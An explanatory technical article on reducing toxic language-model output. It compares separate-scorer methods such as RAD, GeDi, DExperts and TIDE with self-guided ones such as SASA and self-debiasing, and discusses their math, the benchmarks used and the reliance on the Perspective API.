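# Reducing Toxic Output Without a Separate Reward Model: When a Language Model's Own Probabilities Are Enough

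## What a toxicity scorer does and what removing it would mean

Detoxification is the practice of making a language model less likely to write insults, threats, slurs and other abuse. Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the web, and they reproduce the abuse in that text. Researchers have tried training models further on cleaner text and changing how models pick their words. Many of the stronger methods rely on a scorer, a separate model that rates text for toxicity. Self-guided methods instead use the generating model itself to compute the toxicity signal from its word probabilities, its internal representations (the lists of numbers into which it converts a text before predicting the next word), or its answers when asked whether a text is toxic.

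A developer who wants to drop the separate scorer has to know what it contributes and how much of that the generator can replace.

### Likelihood, toxicity and reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the text so far. A program draws one word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Actual systems use tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, but "word" stands for both here. The likelihood of a word is its probability given the preceding text, and the likelihood of a longer text is the product of the likelihoods of its words. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), calculates the likelihood of "I want English food" using a small model of questions people put to a restaurant guide. "I" opens a sentence with probability 0.25, "want" follows "I" with probability 0.33, "English" follows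 "want" with probability 0.0011, "food" follows "English" with probability 0.5, and the sentence stops after "food" with probability 0.68. The product is 0.000031. This model looks back only one word and a large language model uses all the preceding text, but the multiplication is the same.

Likelihood measures how expected a text is, not whether it is abusive. After half a page of quarrelling, an insult may well be the most likely next word. Raw likelihood therefore doesn't work as a toxicity score, and a self-guided method has to compute another quantity from the model, such as how much a word's likelihood changes when the prompt calls for abuse.

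Most of this literature takes its definition of toxicity from the Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. It takes a short text and returns a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines toxicity broadly, so that it covers any remark rude or unreasonable enough to drive other people out of a conversation. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that toxicity differs from hate speech, which targets people for characteristics such as religion or ethnicity and need not be rude in tone. A low toxicity score is therefore weak evidence that a text contains no hate speech.

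A separate scorer becomes a reward model when its ratings guide another model's training or generation. Developers build reward models in two main ways. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method for chat models, in which people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt and developers train a network so that the difference between its ratings of the two answers predicts the choice. Toxicity work more often starts from ratings of single texts. For *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) trained GPT-2 Small, a language model that is tiny by present standards, on about two million online comments, each with a human toxicity label between 0 and 1, until it could predict the label for a new comment. Both methods use a limited set of human judgments to build a model that can rate any text.

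### Prompts, graders and metrics

To test a method, researchers need prompts that can lead a model to produce toxic text. Most later papers use the set from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). To build it, Gehman and colleagues collected sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them with the Perspective API, and sampled 25,000 from each quarter of the score range. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as the prompt. About 22,000 of the resulting 100,000 prompts are themselves toxic, with a score of at least 0.5. Later papers draw their ordinary prompts from the rest.

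The "challenging" subset has 1,225 prompts. Gehman and colleagues ran five language models without any detoxification and selected the prompts that led all five to write at least one continuation scoring 0.9 or more. Many of these prompts are already abusive. Others look innocent but break off where an obscenity fits easily, such as at an opening quotation mark or after a phrase like "full of". Because the prompts were selected for making models fail, the subset is a stress test and can't be used to estimate how often abuse occurs in ordinary use. It also favours abuse that Perspective can detect, because the selection used Perspective's scores.

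Two metrics summarise the results, both computed over 25 continuations of each prompt. Average maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25, averaged over all prompts. The toxic rate is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5. Both are worst-case measures, so they can be much higher than a plain average. For example, if each continuation had an independent 2% chance of scoring above 0.5, the toxic rate would be 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%.

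*Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (Ko, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced SASA (self-disciplined autoregressive sampling), measured the toxicity of Llama-2-7b's output before any steering. On ordinary prompts, the average maximum toxicity was 0.323 and the toxic rate was 0.190. On challenging prompts, they were 0.87 and 0.974, so nearly every prompt produced at least one toxic continuation.

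The scores in all these measurements come from the Perspective API, the usual toxicity grader. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues found using or studying it, 61 used it to evaluate language models. Gehman and colleagues read 100 texts written by GPT-2 and agreed with the API on 80% of them, compared with 88% for a sample of web documents. Its known faults include that it reads each text without context and that Jigsaw retrained it without notice, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. The service runs until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

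A method could reach zero toxicity by writing nonsense, so papers report a measure of fluency beside the toxicity scores. The standard measure is perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns the text a higher probability per word. Noah Smith's lecture notes *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0* define it as 2 raised to the negative average of the words' base-2 log probabilities. This equals the nth root of 1 divided by the text's likelihood, where n is the number of probabilities multiplied to get that likelihood. "I want English food" had a likelihood of 0.000031, the product of five probabilities, so its perplexity is the fifth root of 1/0.000031, or about 8. A model choosing among eight equally likely words at each step would have the same perplexity.

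In the same textbook tables, "I want Chinese food" has a likelihood of 0.00019 and a perplexity of about 5.6. People said it more often to the restaurant guide, though it is no better as English. Perplexity is therefore only a rough inverse measure of fluency. This matters on challenging prompts, where a courteous reply to an obscene opening may be fluent and still surprising.

In detoxification papers, a larger model usually computes the perplexity of each continuation given its prompt. Ko and colleagues used GPT-2 XL to score text from GPT-2 Large, and Llama-2-70b to score text from Llama-2-7b. Other papers measure perplexity differently. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (Schick, Udupa and Schütze, 2021) calculates how well the steered model predicts a fixed collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexities from the two procedures are not comparable.

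### The objective the methods share

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that if the only aim is to maximise expected reward, the best possible model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, so it always writes that text. This happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The remedy is to also keep the model close to the original, because the original model's probabilities make its text fluent and varied.

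Write p₀(w) for the original probability of a candidate word w, p(w) for the new probability, and r(w) for the reward that the text would earn with w added. The objective is to choose p so as to maximise

Σ p(w) r(w) − (1/β) Σ p(w) log [p(w) / p₀(w)]

where both sums run over all candidate words and the new probabilities add up to 1. The left-hand sum is the expected reward. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another; it is zero when p equals p₀ and grows as they part. The steering strength β sets the exchange rate between the two aims.

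Ko and colleagues give the proof, which is short. At the best p, a small shift of probability from one word to another must leave the objective unchanged. That holds only if r(w) − (1/β) log [p(w)/p₀(w)] has the same value for every word. Solving for p(w) gives

p(w) = p₀(w) × exp(β × r(w)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability is proportional to the old probability times exp(β × reward). The objective has only one peak, so this solution is the maximum.

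Suppose that after "You are" a model gives "stupid" a probability of 0.6 and "late" a probability of 0.4, and that their rewards are 0.1 and 0.9. With β = 0, the probabilities don't change. With β = 1, the probability of "stupid" falls to 0.40, and with β = 5 it falls to 0.03. Adding 10 to both rewards would not change these results, because the extra factor cancels when we divide by Z. Rafailov and colleagues prove this in general. Multiplying both rewards by 10 has the same effect as multiplying β by 10, so β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the reward, and equal values of β in two methods do not imply equally strong steering. Korbak and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues both divide the reward by β instead of multiplying, so a large β in their papers means weak steering.

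The formula uses one number for each candidate, and its derivation does not depend on where that number comes from. In RAD (reward-augmented decoding, Deng and Raffel's method), it comes from a separate network. In SASA, it comes from a linear classifier on the generator's own representations and is not a likelihood. The number can also come from likelihoods, by comparing how probable a word is under two different prompts. Self-debiasing, the method of Schick and colleagues, does this and multiplies the word's old probability by a factor that shrinks for suspect words. A list of banned words also fits the formula, as the extreme case in which the factor is zero.

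Korbak and colleagues conclude that, in general, choosing the target probabilities is a separate problem from reaching them. A developer can retrain the model until its probabilities approach the target, or leave the model unchanged and adjust the probabilities as it generates text. Neither method determines which score to use.

A method that steers word by word needs a score that works on unfinished sentences and is fast enough to rate many candidates at every step. Above all, the score has to rank the candidates correctly. The proof guarantees the best balance between a given reward and closeness to the original model, but it doesn't guarantee that the reward is accurate. If a classifier scores a politely worded slur highly, the formula makes the slur more likely. The proof for SASA also covers only one step at a time. A word can score well when it is chosen and still begin a sentence that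 turns toxic, so making the optimal choice at each step may not produce the best text.

### Four meanings of "external"

Published comparisons differ in how they describe SASA's self-sufficiency. Ko and colleagues list it as needing no retraining and no external model. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026) also lists it as having no external components, but marks it as dependent on human intervention. The two descriptions are compatible because "external" covers four separate things, and a method can remove one while keeping the others.

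The most visible kind of toxicity scorer is a second network that runs while the model generates. In RAD, for example, a small reward model rates the candidate tokens at each step. Removing this network frees memory and leaves one less model to maintain, but it can save less computation than expected. Self-debiasing, for example, has no second network but must run the generator on a second version of the prompt.

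SASA does not use a separate network as RAD does, but it still depends on human labels. Ko and colleagues fitted its boundary between toxic and non-toxic text to about two million human-labeled comments from the same Jigsaw collection that Deng and Raffel had used for RAD. Anyone working in a language without such a collection, or on a harm that the labels do not cover, would lack the data for either method. Similarly, direct preference optimization (DPO), developed by Rafailov and colleagues, trains a language model on preferences without fitting a separate reward model, but people still have to say which of two answers they prefer.

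Supervision can also come from a model's earlier training, where it is easy to overlook. Developers of chat models use human examples and preferences to train them to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. A method that later asks such a model whether a text is toxic relies on this alignment training. Zhang and colleagues, who have a model detect and rewrite its own toxic sentences and then train it on the pairs with DPO, describe their framework as free of external modules and data annotation. In a preliminary test, they asked several models to label texts from ToxiGen, a collection of mostly implicit, machine-written hate and harmless counterparts. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.995, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. The base version, without that tuning, reached 0.734 and flagged 53% of the harmless texts as toxic. Part of the gap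 may reflect practice in answering questions rather than a better grasp of toxicity. This makes little practical difference, since Zhang and colleagues chose only instruction-tuned models for their framework.

A developer still needs an independent grader, meaning a person or model that judges the output and had no part in steering it. A model that has steered by its own signal is badly placed to check the output, because whatever the signal misses during writing it will probably miss again during checking. The grader is the one external element that a developer cannot drop without losing the ability to tell whether the steering worked.

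| Method | Second network while generating | Human labels behind the signal | Reliance on earlier alignment training | Grader in the published tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | Yes, a small reward model | Yes, about 2 million comments | None | Perspective API |
| SASA | No | Yes, about 2 million comments | Not required | Perspective API |
| Self-debiasing | No | No, only a written description of the unwanted text | Not required | Perspective API |
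| Self-generated training data (Zhang and colleagues) | No | No new labels | Heavy | Perspective API |

Self-debiasing is the most self-sufficient of the four methods, but Schick and colleagues took its descriptions of unwanted text, such as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language", almost word for word from Perspective's documentation, and then used Perspective to judge the results. RAD and SASA both learned from labelled comments published by Jigsaw, which makes Perspective. Three of the four methods were therefore built on Jigsaw's notion of toxicity and then graded with Jigsaw's tool, so their scores measure how well they match that notion more directly than they measure how much harm the text would do.

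## How a separate scorer steers generation

RAD leaves the generator unchanged and handles toxicity entirely in a small separate network. A developer who removes that network has to replace what it does at each word.

### Training a scorer on unfinished text

Deng and Raffel began with GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They replaced its final layer, which produces a score for every word in the vocabulary, with one that produces a single number, the reward. They then trained the network for five passes through the Jigsaw comments. For detoxification, the reward has to be high when the toxicity label is low. On comments held back from training, the mean squared error was 0.0147, which means a typical error of about 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

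The labels belong to finished comments, but during generation the scorer has to rate text that breaks off in the middle. Deng and Raffel therefore trained it to predict the comment's label after every word. If r_t is the prediction after the first t words, r̂ is the correct value and l is the comment's length, training minimises

Σ t (r_t − r̂)² / [l(l + 1)/2]

with the sum running from t = 1 to t = l. In a four-word comment, the four errors count for 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the total. Early errors count least, which is sensible, since the first word or two of a comment seldom settle how it will end.

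When the scorer is trained with squared error, its best prediction for a fragment is roughly the average label of the comments that begin with that fragment. RAD's rating of "You are" therefore reflects, to a small extent, how the text is likely to continue. But that likelihood is based on what commenters wrote next, which may differ from what the generator would write.

### From ratings to the next word

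At each step the generator computes a raw score, or logit, for every word in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. RAD keeps only the k words with the highest logits (k was 20 or 50 in the tests on GPT-2 Large), appends each of them to the text so far, and runs the scorer on the k resulting texts. If z is the list of logits and ρ the list of rewards, the new probabilities are

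softmax(z + βρ)

and the program draws the next word from them. Adding βρ to a logit multiplies the word's probability by exp(βρ) before rescaling, so this is the formula of the shared objective, restricted to k candidates.

Deng and Raffel tried steering strengths (β) from 10 to 300 on GPT-2 Large. These values are less extreme than they look because the rewards lie between 0 and 1. When two candidates differ by 0.1 in reward, β = 10 shifts the odds between them by a factor of 2.7, and β = 50 by a factor of about 148.

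Suppose the prompt is so abusive that all 20 candidates score between 0.10 and 0.12. Even with β = 50, the scorer changes the odds between the best and worst candidates by a factor of no more than 2.7. A polite word ranked 21st can't be chosen, however high its score would have been, because only the top 20 are scored.

A one-directional design reduces the computation needed to rate 20 candidates at every step. In a one-directional network, the internal representation of a word depends only on the words before it, so adding a word at the end leaves the earlier representations unchanged. The program can store them and compute only the new one. In a bidirectional classifier such as BERT, each word's representation also depends on the words after it, so the program has to process the whole text again for every candidate.

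For a 20-word continuation with 20 candidates at each step, a scorer that started afresh for each candidate would process 20 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 4,200 words, and the prompt again each time. Using stored representations reduces this to 400 words plus one pass over the prompt. In general, the work grows with km instead of km², where k is the number of candidates at each step and m is the number of words to write. This takes more memory, because the program has to keep and copy the representations for every candidate. Deng and Raffel's published code also places a copy of the scorer on each graphics processor.

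### GeDi and DExperts: language models as scorers

RAD still has to run its scorer once per candidate. A language model produces a probability for every possible next word in one run, so two earlier methods use extra language models as scorers.

*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) fine-tunes GPT-2 Medium on labelled texts, each paired with a code for its class. During generation, this model runs twice on the same text, once with the code for wanted text and once with the code for unwanted text. Bayes' rule converts the two likelihoods into the probability that the text, with a given word added, belongs to the wanted class. Suppose that after "You are" the model gives "stupid" a probability of 0.02 under the non-toxic code and 0.20 under the toxic one. If both classes are equally likely beforehand, the chance that the text is non-toxic is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20), or about 9%. For "late",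 with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.03, the chance is 67%. The actual calculation includes all the words so far and corrects for length. *GeDi* multiplies the generator's probability for each word by this class probability raised to a power above 1, and removes some of the worst-rated words.

Two runs of the scorer, one with each class's code, score every word in the vocabulary, while a RAD-style classifier would need a run for each of 20,000 or more words. Comparing the two runs also cancels out word preferences that the classes share. For example, a scorer trained on film reviews makes "cinematic" more likely under both codes, so the comparison removes that shared increase.

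Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, used two separate models. They fine-tuned an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 Jigsaw comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and an "expert" on about 1.4 million that no annotator had. The new probability of a word is proportional to

P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α

where P, P⁺ and P⁻ are its probabilities under the generator, the expert and the anti-expert, and α is the steering strength. With the numbers above and α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues used, "stupid" keeps a hundredth of its weight and "late" gains a factor of four before rescaling.

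On ordinary prompts, DExperts lowered the average maximum toxicity of GPT-2 Large from 0.527 to 0.314. Liu and colleagues also tried using the generator in place of the expert, which left the toxic anti-expert as the only extra model. Average maximum toxicity was then 0.352, but perplexity rose to 52, compared with 32 with both extra models and 25 without steering. They suspect that the generator and the anti-expert differ in too many ways besides toxicity for the contrast to work well. Self-debiasing replaces the anti-expert too, using the generator with a different prompt.

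The signals in GeDi and DExperts are likelihoods in the strict sense, unlike RAD's reward. But they come from models other than the generator, trained on labelled text, so they count as separate scorers. A method that steers by likelihoods can therefore need as much training and labelled data as one that uses a reward model.

### Toxicity scores as a training reward

A scorer can also steer the generator during training. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces texts, the scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make highly rated texts more probable. After training, generation needs no scorer and takes no more computation than before.

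Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 Large with the Perspective API as the reward model in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. In the usual method, which they call holistic, the model receives one reward after it finishes its text, equal to 1 minus the toxicity score. Their fine-grained version queries the API after every sentence. The reward for each sentence is the toxicity score of the text before it minus the score of the text including it. Both versions also subtract a penalty at each word for diverging from the original model's probabilities.

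If a text scores 0.05 after one sentence, 0.60 after two and 0.55 after three, and empty text counts as zero, the sentence rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05. Sentence rewards always add up to the negative of the final score, here −0.55, because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. The total is therefore the same as the holistic reward apart from a constant. But the second sentence now receives the penalty for the abuse it introduced, so the training algorithm no longer has to infer from many examples which sentence caused the penalty.

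Over four continuations per prompt, the average maximum toxicity was 0.192 for the untrained generator, 0.130 after holistic training and 0.081 after fine-grained training. Their perplexities were 9.6, 11.8 and 9.8, respectively. GeDi and DExperts had toxicity scores of 0.154 and 0.136 in the same test, with perplexities above 22, but the comparison favors the trained models because Perspective supplied their reward and also graded the outputs. Fine-grained training also needs more scorer queries per example.

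Scoring even smaller units does not automatically help. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) compares rewards for single tokens with rewards for short meaningful segments. In its examples, the token-level model gave inconsistent rewards to fragments of the same word and kept giving high rewards within a sentence the generator was repeating. The segment-level model gave the repetition low rewards.

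### Reward-guided decoding in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on steering during generation returns to GeDi's idea that one run of the scorer should cover every candidate. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) introduces a reward model that rates the whole vocabulary at once. It also argues that existing reward models pick poor extensions of unfinished text, and trains its own to find the best next token. In *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025), which covers models that take images as well as text, the reward model is itself a language model. Each new token takes one run of the generator and one of the reward model, whereas some earlier methods had to write a full response for each candidate before rating it.

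*TARo* (2026) builds on GenARM (2024), a method of this type. GenARM trains a language model on human preferences so that the log-likelihood it assigns to a response serves as the reward. This log-likelihood is a sum of one term per token, and GenARM adds each term to the generator's scores with a fixed weight. TARo trains a small network, called a router, that adjusts the weight for each token. RAD, by contrast, uses the same β for every token.

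Other designs rate longer stretches of text. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) has the generator propose several next segments, rates them, and continues from the chosen one. It keeps the generator's stored computation to avoid processing the prompt again. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) applies the shared objective to complete responses instead of single words.

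Diffusion language models, which fill in masked words at many positions instead of writing from left to right, need a different procedure. The program can calculate how the reward would change with each prediction, but this requires working backwards through the reward model at every step. *FastGuide* (Thaker, MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) does this calculation once per step and reuses it for several words, which makes generation up to 4.4 times faster than reward guidance that handles one word at a time.

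Much of this research has aims other than detoxification. TARo's reward model is for reasoning, and *SyRuP* (2026), which adds a learned reward to a contrast drawn from the generator itself, is meant to make models follow their operator's instructions. The newer designs reduce the compute needed to run a good scorer, but they still require training one.

### The scorer in a method that trains nothing

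*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) presents a method called TIDE. The paper's title suggests that the method uses no scorer. TIDE changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's words when they enter the model. It leaves the generator's parameters and the way it picks words unchanged.

The program makes 8 or 16 copies of the prompt's embeddings, adds different random noise to each, lets the generator complete every copy and has a scorer rate the completions. If X stands for the embeddings, U_i for the i-th noise pattern, μ for its size, N for the number of copies and h for the toxicity score of the completion, then

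g = (1/N) Σ [h(X + μU_i) − h(X)] / μ × U_i

estimates the direction in which toxicity rises fastest. The program moves the embeddings a fixed distance the opposite way and repeats until the completion scores below 0.5. The shifts are so small that the embeddings still decode to the original words, yet the completions change.

The scorer h is the Perspective API. On the challenging prompts, TIDE took an average of 3.17 rounds with GPT-2 Large. Each round needed nine ratings, one for the current embeddings and eight for the noisy copies, which comes to about 29 ratings per prompt. With Llama 3.1-8B and 16 copies, it needed about 54. TIDE depends on a separate scorer at run time as much as RAD does, because it cannot take a step without ratings from Perspective, which Jigsaw trained on human labels. Saglam and Kalogerias list TIDE as needing no learned auxiliary module, which is correct in the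 sense that its user trains nothing.

TIDE's results are also measured with Perspective, the scorer that steers it. On GPT-2 Large, the toxic rate fell from 0.639 to 0.003 over three continuations per prompt. Since TIDE stops when Perspective's score drops below 0.5, and the toxic rate counts scores above 0.5, a rate near zero is almost guaranteed. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that TIDE has access to the grader, and they rescored the texts with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. On GPT-2 Large, at similar perplexity, TIDE's average maximum toxicity was 0.156 against RAD's 0.209 with Perspective, but 0.114 against 0.121 with Detoxify. On Qwen3-4B, TIDE kept its lead with Detoxify, at 0.091 against 0.237.

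TIDE could work with any scorer that returns a continuous number, so in principle the generator could rate its own completions. The published experiments all use Perspective to steer generation.

### What a separate scorer offers and demands

| Method | Scorer | When it runs | Access to the generator | Same tokens as the generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | One small network | At each word, once per candidate | Next-word probabilities | Advisable |
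| GeDi | One language model with two codes | At each word, twice | Next-word probabilities | Required |
| DExperts | A toxic and a non-toxic language model | At each word, once each | Next-word probabilities | Required |
| Wu and colleagues | Perspective API | During training, after each sentence | Parameters | Not needed |
| TIDE | Perspective API | Repeatedly for each prompt | Input embeddings | Not needed |

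The main advantage of a separate scorer is that a developer can choose its training data and change it without changing the generator. After reinforcement learning, a new definition of toxicity means training the generator again. A scorer can also work with little training data. Liu and colleagues trained their expert and anti-expert on about 650 comments each, which took about three minutes on one graphics processor, and reduced toxicity to about GeDi's level. A company with its own definition of unacceptable language could collect that many examples in a week or so.

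The same scorer can also steer several generators. Deng and Raffel used one GPT-2 Small scorer with GPT-2 Large and four LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada through OpenAI's public interface, which returned only the 100 most probable words at each step. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.525 to 0.293. Methods that use a model's internal representations could not have worked through that interface.

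A separately trained scorer may also make different mistakes from the generator, and so detect abuse that the generator's own signal would miss. But many of their errors will overlap if scorer and generator learned from similar web text, or if the scorer and a self-guided method use the same Jigsaw labels. A scorer as small as RAD's may also miss meanings that a far larger generator represents well.

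The drawbacks of a separate scorer are that it needs labeled data, training and memory for a second model, and that its tokens may not match the generator's. GeDi and DExperts combine two models' outputs token by token, so both models must divide text into the same tokens. RAD passes text to its scorer, so the two models can use different tokens. But its scorer, GPT-2 Small, splits text differently from LLaMA, and Deng and Raffel think the resulting odd fragments distorted the scorer's ratings and may explain why RAD did less well on LLaMA. They recommend using a small model from the generator's own family as the scorer, so a developer who changes generators may still need a new scorer.

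Using someone else's scorer avoids the training but brings other risks. When Deng and Raffel rescored the DExperts outputs with Perspective in 2023, the average maximum toxicity was 0.201 instead of 0.314, so a threshold set in 2021 would have meant something different two years later. Access is uncertain too. Deng and Raffel thank the Perspective team for raising their query limits, as do Saglam and Kalogerias, but Jigsaw stopped taking requests for higher limits in February 2026, ahead of the service's closure.

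## Scoring with the model's own word probabilities

A developer without a second network can ask the generator itself whether a text is abusive and measure the probability it assigns to "Yes". That probability might show whether the text is abusive, which the likelihood of the text alone doesn't. *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* used this idea to detect abusive text and then, with a different prompt, to steer the generator's output.

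### Self-diagnosis

Schick and colleagues put the text in quotation marks and add a question such as "Does the above text contain a threat?" The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the program looks up how likely the model finds "Yes" and "No" as the next word. The score is

P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.06 and "No" has 0.02, the score is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75, even though the model puts 92% of its probability on other words. Dividing by the sum of the two probabilities makes the method usable on models not trained to answer questions.

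The test covered six attributes that Perspective rates: toxicity, severe toxicity, sexually explicit language, threats, profanity and identity attacks. For each one, Schick and colleagues took the 10,000 GPT-2 sentences that Perspective rated highest and the 10,000 it rated lowest. A sentence counted as having the attribute if Perspective's score was above 0.5. They used another 2,000 examples to choose the score at which each model's answer counted as a yes, so the accuracy figures depend on a small amount of outside labelling.

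Larger models were more accurate. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7%, and the largest T5, a Google model with 11 billion, averaged 87.3%. But T5 was judging sentences written by GPT-2, so its score shows how well it works as a separate grader, and GPT2-XL's 72.7% is the best result for a model judging text from its own family.

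On toxicity alone, GPT2-XL's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with Perspective's. This is close to the 0.65 that Gehman and colleagues found between human annotators and Perspective on a small sample. But GPT2-XL's figure is probably inflated, because its test set left out the middle of Perspective's range, where texts are hardest to judge, and a sample of extremes usually raises a correlation.

The share of toxic text in the test set also matters. Suppose a model classifies 87.3% of toxic texts and 87.3% of harmless texts correctly, and 2% of the texts are toxic. Out of 1,000 texts, it would flag about 17 of the 20 toxic ones and about 124 of the 980 harmless ones, so only about one in eight flagged texts would be toxic.

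*Combating Toxic Language* (2025) found a similar gap with newer models, which were prompted without examples to classify comments from software developers. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest accuracy, 0.85, but its F1 score on toxic comments, which combines the share of toxic comments caught with the share of flags that were correct, was only 0.50. DeepSeek-chat caught the largest share of toxic comments, 54%. Classifiers trained on this kind of text did substantially better. All three models tested have since had successors, and Llama-3.1-8B separated the machine-written texts of ToxiGen almost perfectly in Zhang and colleagues' test. A developer should therefore measure self-diagnosis on the kind of text the product will handle.

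### Sensitivity to wording

Unlike a trained classifier's score, a self-diagnosis score depends on the prompt as well as the text, so Schick and colleagues varied the prompt. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with "true" and "false" made little difference, as did most changes to the wording of the question. Removing the quotation marks around the text lowered accuracy slightly. Removing the words "Question:" and "Answer:", which carry no information about toxicity, lowered it severely for almost every model.

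They also tested different descriptions of toxicity. When the question mentioned only "toxic language", the smaller models did no better than chance, while the larger ones still worked reasonably well. GPT2-XL did about equally well with every description. Both T5 models did best with wording taken from Perspective's documentation, which is unsurprising because the labels also came from Perspective.

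Larger models were less sensitive to prompt wording, but the problem remains. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) used the word probabilities of 16 models to judge whether statements were true, and found that minimal changes to the instructions could skew the results. The study did not cover toxicity, but it obtained its answers in much the same way as self-diagnosis does. Anyone using self-diagnosis should settle on one exact prompt, test it, and retest it after changing the model.

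Self-diagnosis is also limited as a steering method because it works only on existing text. A program could generate several texts and discard those that fail, but this wastes computation and doesn't help if every text is abusive.

### Self-debiasing

Self-debiasing works on each word as the model writes it. The generator runs once on the ordinary text and once on the same text with a sentence in front that invites abuse, such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language:". Words that become likelier under the second prompt are suspect. If p(w) is the probability of a word w after the ordinary text and p′(w) its probability after the inviting prompt, the method computes

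Δ(w) = p(w) − p′(w)

When Δ is zero or positive, the word keeps its weight. When Δ is negative, the program multiplies p(w) by exp(λΔ), which lies between 0 and 1. It then rescales all the weights so they add up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "You are", the model has three candidates, and λ = 10.

| Next word | Ordinary prompt | Inviting prompt | Δ | Factor | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
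| late | 0.50 | 0.30 | +0.20 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.70 |
| stupid | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 | exp(−3) ≈ 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
| early | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.10 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.28 |

The probability of "stupid" falls from 0.30 to about 0.02, while "late" remains 2.5 times as likely as "early". The ratio between any two words that the method does not flag stays the same, because both keep their original weights and the program divides both by the same total.

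The rule is a special case of the objective that RAD and SASA share. If a word's reward is Δ when Δ is negative and zero otherwise, exp(λΔ) is the factor exp(β × reward), with λ in place of β. In their experiments, Schick and colleagues kept the factor from falling below 0.01. Without that floor, some probabilities were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and a single zero makes perplexity infinite.

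Schick and colleagues prompt for toxic text, rather than for text that is *not* toxic, for two main reasons. First, language models of the time handled negation poorly. Second, a sentence announcing that the following text is not racist makes the reader expect something to do with race, so the instruction would affect every word, even in a text about the weather. Prompting for toxic text also extends easily to several kinds of abuse. The generator runs once for each description, and each word gets its lowest Δ across the descriptions.

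### What the comparison measures

Bayes' rule explains why comparing two likelihoods says something about toxicity. Write T for "this text is toxic" and x for the text so far. Then

P(T | x, w) = P(T | x) × P(w | x, T) / P(w | x)

Adding the word w multiplies the chance that the text is toxic by this fraction. Self-debiasing uses p′(w) for the numerator and p(w) for the denominator. In the example, the fraction is 2 for "stupid", 0.6 for "late" and 0.5 for "early", so a 20% chance of being toxic would become 40%, 12% or 10%, respectively. Δ is negative exactly when the fraction is above 1, so the method flags the words that make the text more likely to be toxic.

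Classifier-free guidance, a technique used in image generators, is based on the same argument. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) derives it for text by applying Bayes' rule to the classifier's probability, which leaves a combination of two predictions, one made with the desired property specified and one without. A single network can make both predictions if its developers sometimes leave out the property during training. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) points out that an ordinary language model needs no such training, because it can already predict words with or without a given prompt.

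The argument assumes that a sentence announcing abuse changes the model's predictions in the same way that conditioning on actual abuse would. The model must at least be able to match the description to abusive text, and the smallest GPT-2's self-diagnosis results suggest that some models can't. The sentence might also raise the probability of quotation marks, slang or second-person address, which the method would then penalise too.

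The two sets of probabilities may also be inconsistent with each other. If "You are" already had a 60% chance of opening a toxic text, a fraction of 2 would raise that chance to an impossible 120%. In a consistent model, the fraction therefore can't exceed 1/P(T | x). When the prompt is certain to count as toxic, this limit is 1, and the comparison should provide no information because the inviting sentence only repeats what is already clear from the prompt. Self-debiasing still reduces toxicity on abusive prompts, which suggests that the inviting sentence acts partly as encouragement to write more abuse, not just as information.

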